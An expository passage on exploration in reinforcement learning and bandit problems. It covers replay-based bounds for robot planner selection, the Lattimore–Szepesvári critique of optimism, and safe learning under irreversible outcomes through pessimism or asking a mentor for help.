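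If even this limit is high, the robot can rule the planner out without driving anywhere. For each planner, it takes the higher of the replay limit and the value from the bandit rule, then picks the planner with the lowest result.

The limit is higher, and so more useful, if the program assumes that unseen space contains no shortcuts and turns the replayed planner back. Average total regret after 100 trips was:

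| Environment | Bandit rule alone | Replay, shortcuts possible | Replay, no shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, green path to goal | 4,761 | 1,181 | 573 |
| Maze, grey path to goal | 3,879 | 1,077 | 565 |
| Maze, random green path | 4,892 | 1,249 | 787 |
| Original offices | 8,495 | 7,310 | 327 |
| Offices with swapped colours | 10,949 | 9,616 | 3,737 |

With the no-shortcuts assumption, replay cut regret by 66% to 96%. The assumption is true in the mazes, where only one route leads to the goal, but false in the offices, which have loops. There the supposed lower limit can be too high, so the robot could reject a good planner. Only the fully optimistic version keeps its long-term guarantee in the offices, and it cut regret by 12% to 14%. A shortcut could exist almost anywhere in an office, so the optimistic limit rules out very little.

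### Avoiding the most informative option

The argument for R-max shows that an optimistic agent learns whenever it falls short, but not that it learns as efficiently as possible. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) constructed a simple problem where such an agent can do far worse than necessary.

The payoffs depend on two unknown numbers, a and b, and each observed payoff includes random noise. The agent knows how each option depends on them:

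| Option | Average payoff | True value when a = 1 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 |
| 2 | b | 0 |
| 3 | (1 − ε)a + 16εb | 1 − ε |

With a = 1, option 3 is better than option 1 only if b exceeds 1/16, so the agent needs a fairly precise estimate of b. Option 2 shows b directly but loses 1 in payoff per play. Option 3 loses only ε per play, but b changes its payoff so little that the noise hides the effect.

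In the long run, the way to learn b with the least loss is to play option 2 about 512 ln n times in n rounds, for a total loss of 512 ln n. A standard optimistic agent plays it only about 8 ln n times. By then, even an optimistic estimate of b is below 1, so option 2 can't be the best choice, and the agent stops playing it. To rule out option 3, the agent has to play that option about (2/ε²) ln n times, for a loss of about (2/ε) ln n. With ε = 0.0001, that is nearly 40 times the loss of the best strategy, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

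Similarly, climbing a hill may take a traveller out of their way but be the best way to see which road to town is open. An agent that only follows routes that might be the shortest will not climb the hill.

The loss appears only over a very long time. An agent that plays option 3 in every round loses 0.0001 per round, or 100 in a million rounds, by which point 512 ln n is already about 7,000. With these numbers, the optimistic agent can't fall behind until after roughly 90 million rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that the practical relevance of their long-run analysis can be questioned, and note that optimism is close to optimal when judged by its worst case over all problems.

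Other rules can avoid the problem by weighing what an option would reveal against the reward lost by choosing it. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tested several on a similar three-option problem. The paper's algorithms had much lower regret than LinUCB, a standard optimistic rule, and the best of them did about as well as information-directed sampling, which makes this trade-off explicitly.

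### Learning when mistakes are permanent

An agent may learn that an action was a mistake only when it can no longer undo it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. It risks permanent low reward if it tries either action, but it may miss the high reward if it rules one out. No learning rule can guarantee a good result without some further assumption.

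R-max has the same problem. Its guarantee is measured against the best average reward available from the worst starting point, so an agent that has landed in Hell still meets it. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge this limitation. They argue that an agent can't learn that an action was right without trying the others, so their results are mainly of interest where every situation can be reached from every other.

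Plaut (2025) argues in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism effectively assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. When errors are irreparable, Plaut recommends that the agent be pessimistic and prefer inaction to a risky action if it has too little evidence. This works for a traveller who can stay at home or take the ring road, but not for a drone for which doing nothing is unsafe because it is already too close to a wall to stop.

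An agent must also be able to foresee the danger. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) examines world models that predict the average of the possible next states, as models trained to minimise squared error tend to do. Suppose a robot is on a narrow bridge, and an action moves it one metre left or right with equal probability. Either move makes it fall, but the average outcome is the middle of the bridge, so the model predicts that the action is safe. The paper proves that a planner that uses only the average predicted future cannot avoid irreversible outcomes, no matter how long it searches or how often it replans.

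Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues let the agent ask for help instead. The agent measures how similar its situation is to earlier ones. If the situation is too unfamiliar, it asks a mentor what to do, and can then use the answer in similar situations. In the same way, a traveller at the edge of an unknown bog could ask a local guide rather than test the ground.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average loss compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both fall towards zero. They believe this may be the first such proof for an agent that faces irreversible mistakes in an unlimited range of situations and cannot start again.

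The agent can do only as well as its mentor, and similar situations must require similar actions. Learning can also be very slow. The guaranteed limit on total loss grows with the number of steps to the power (2d + 1)/(2d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the limit on average loss per step therefore takes about 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and about 4 million times as many with ten.
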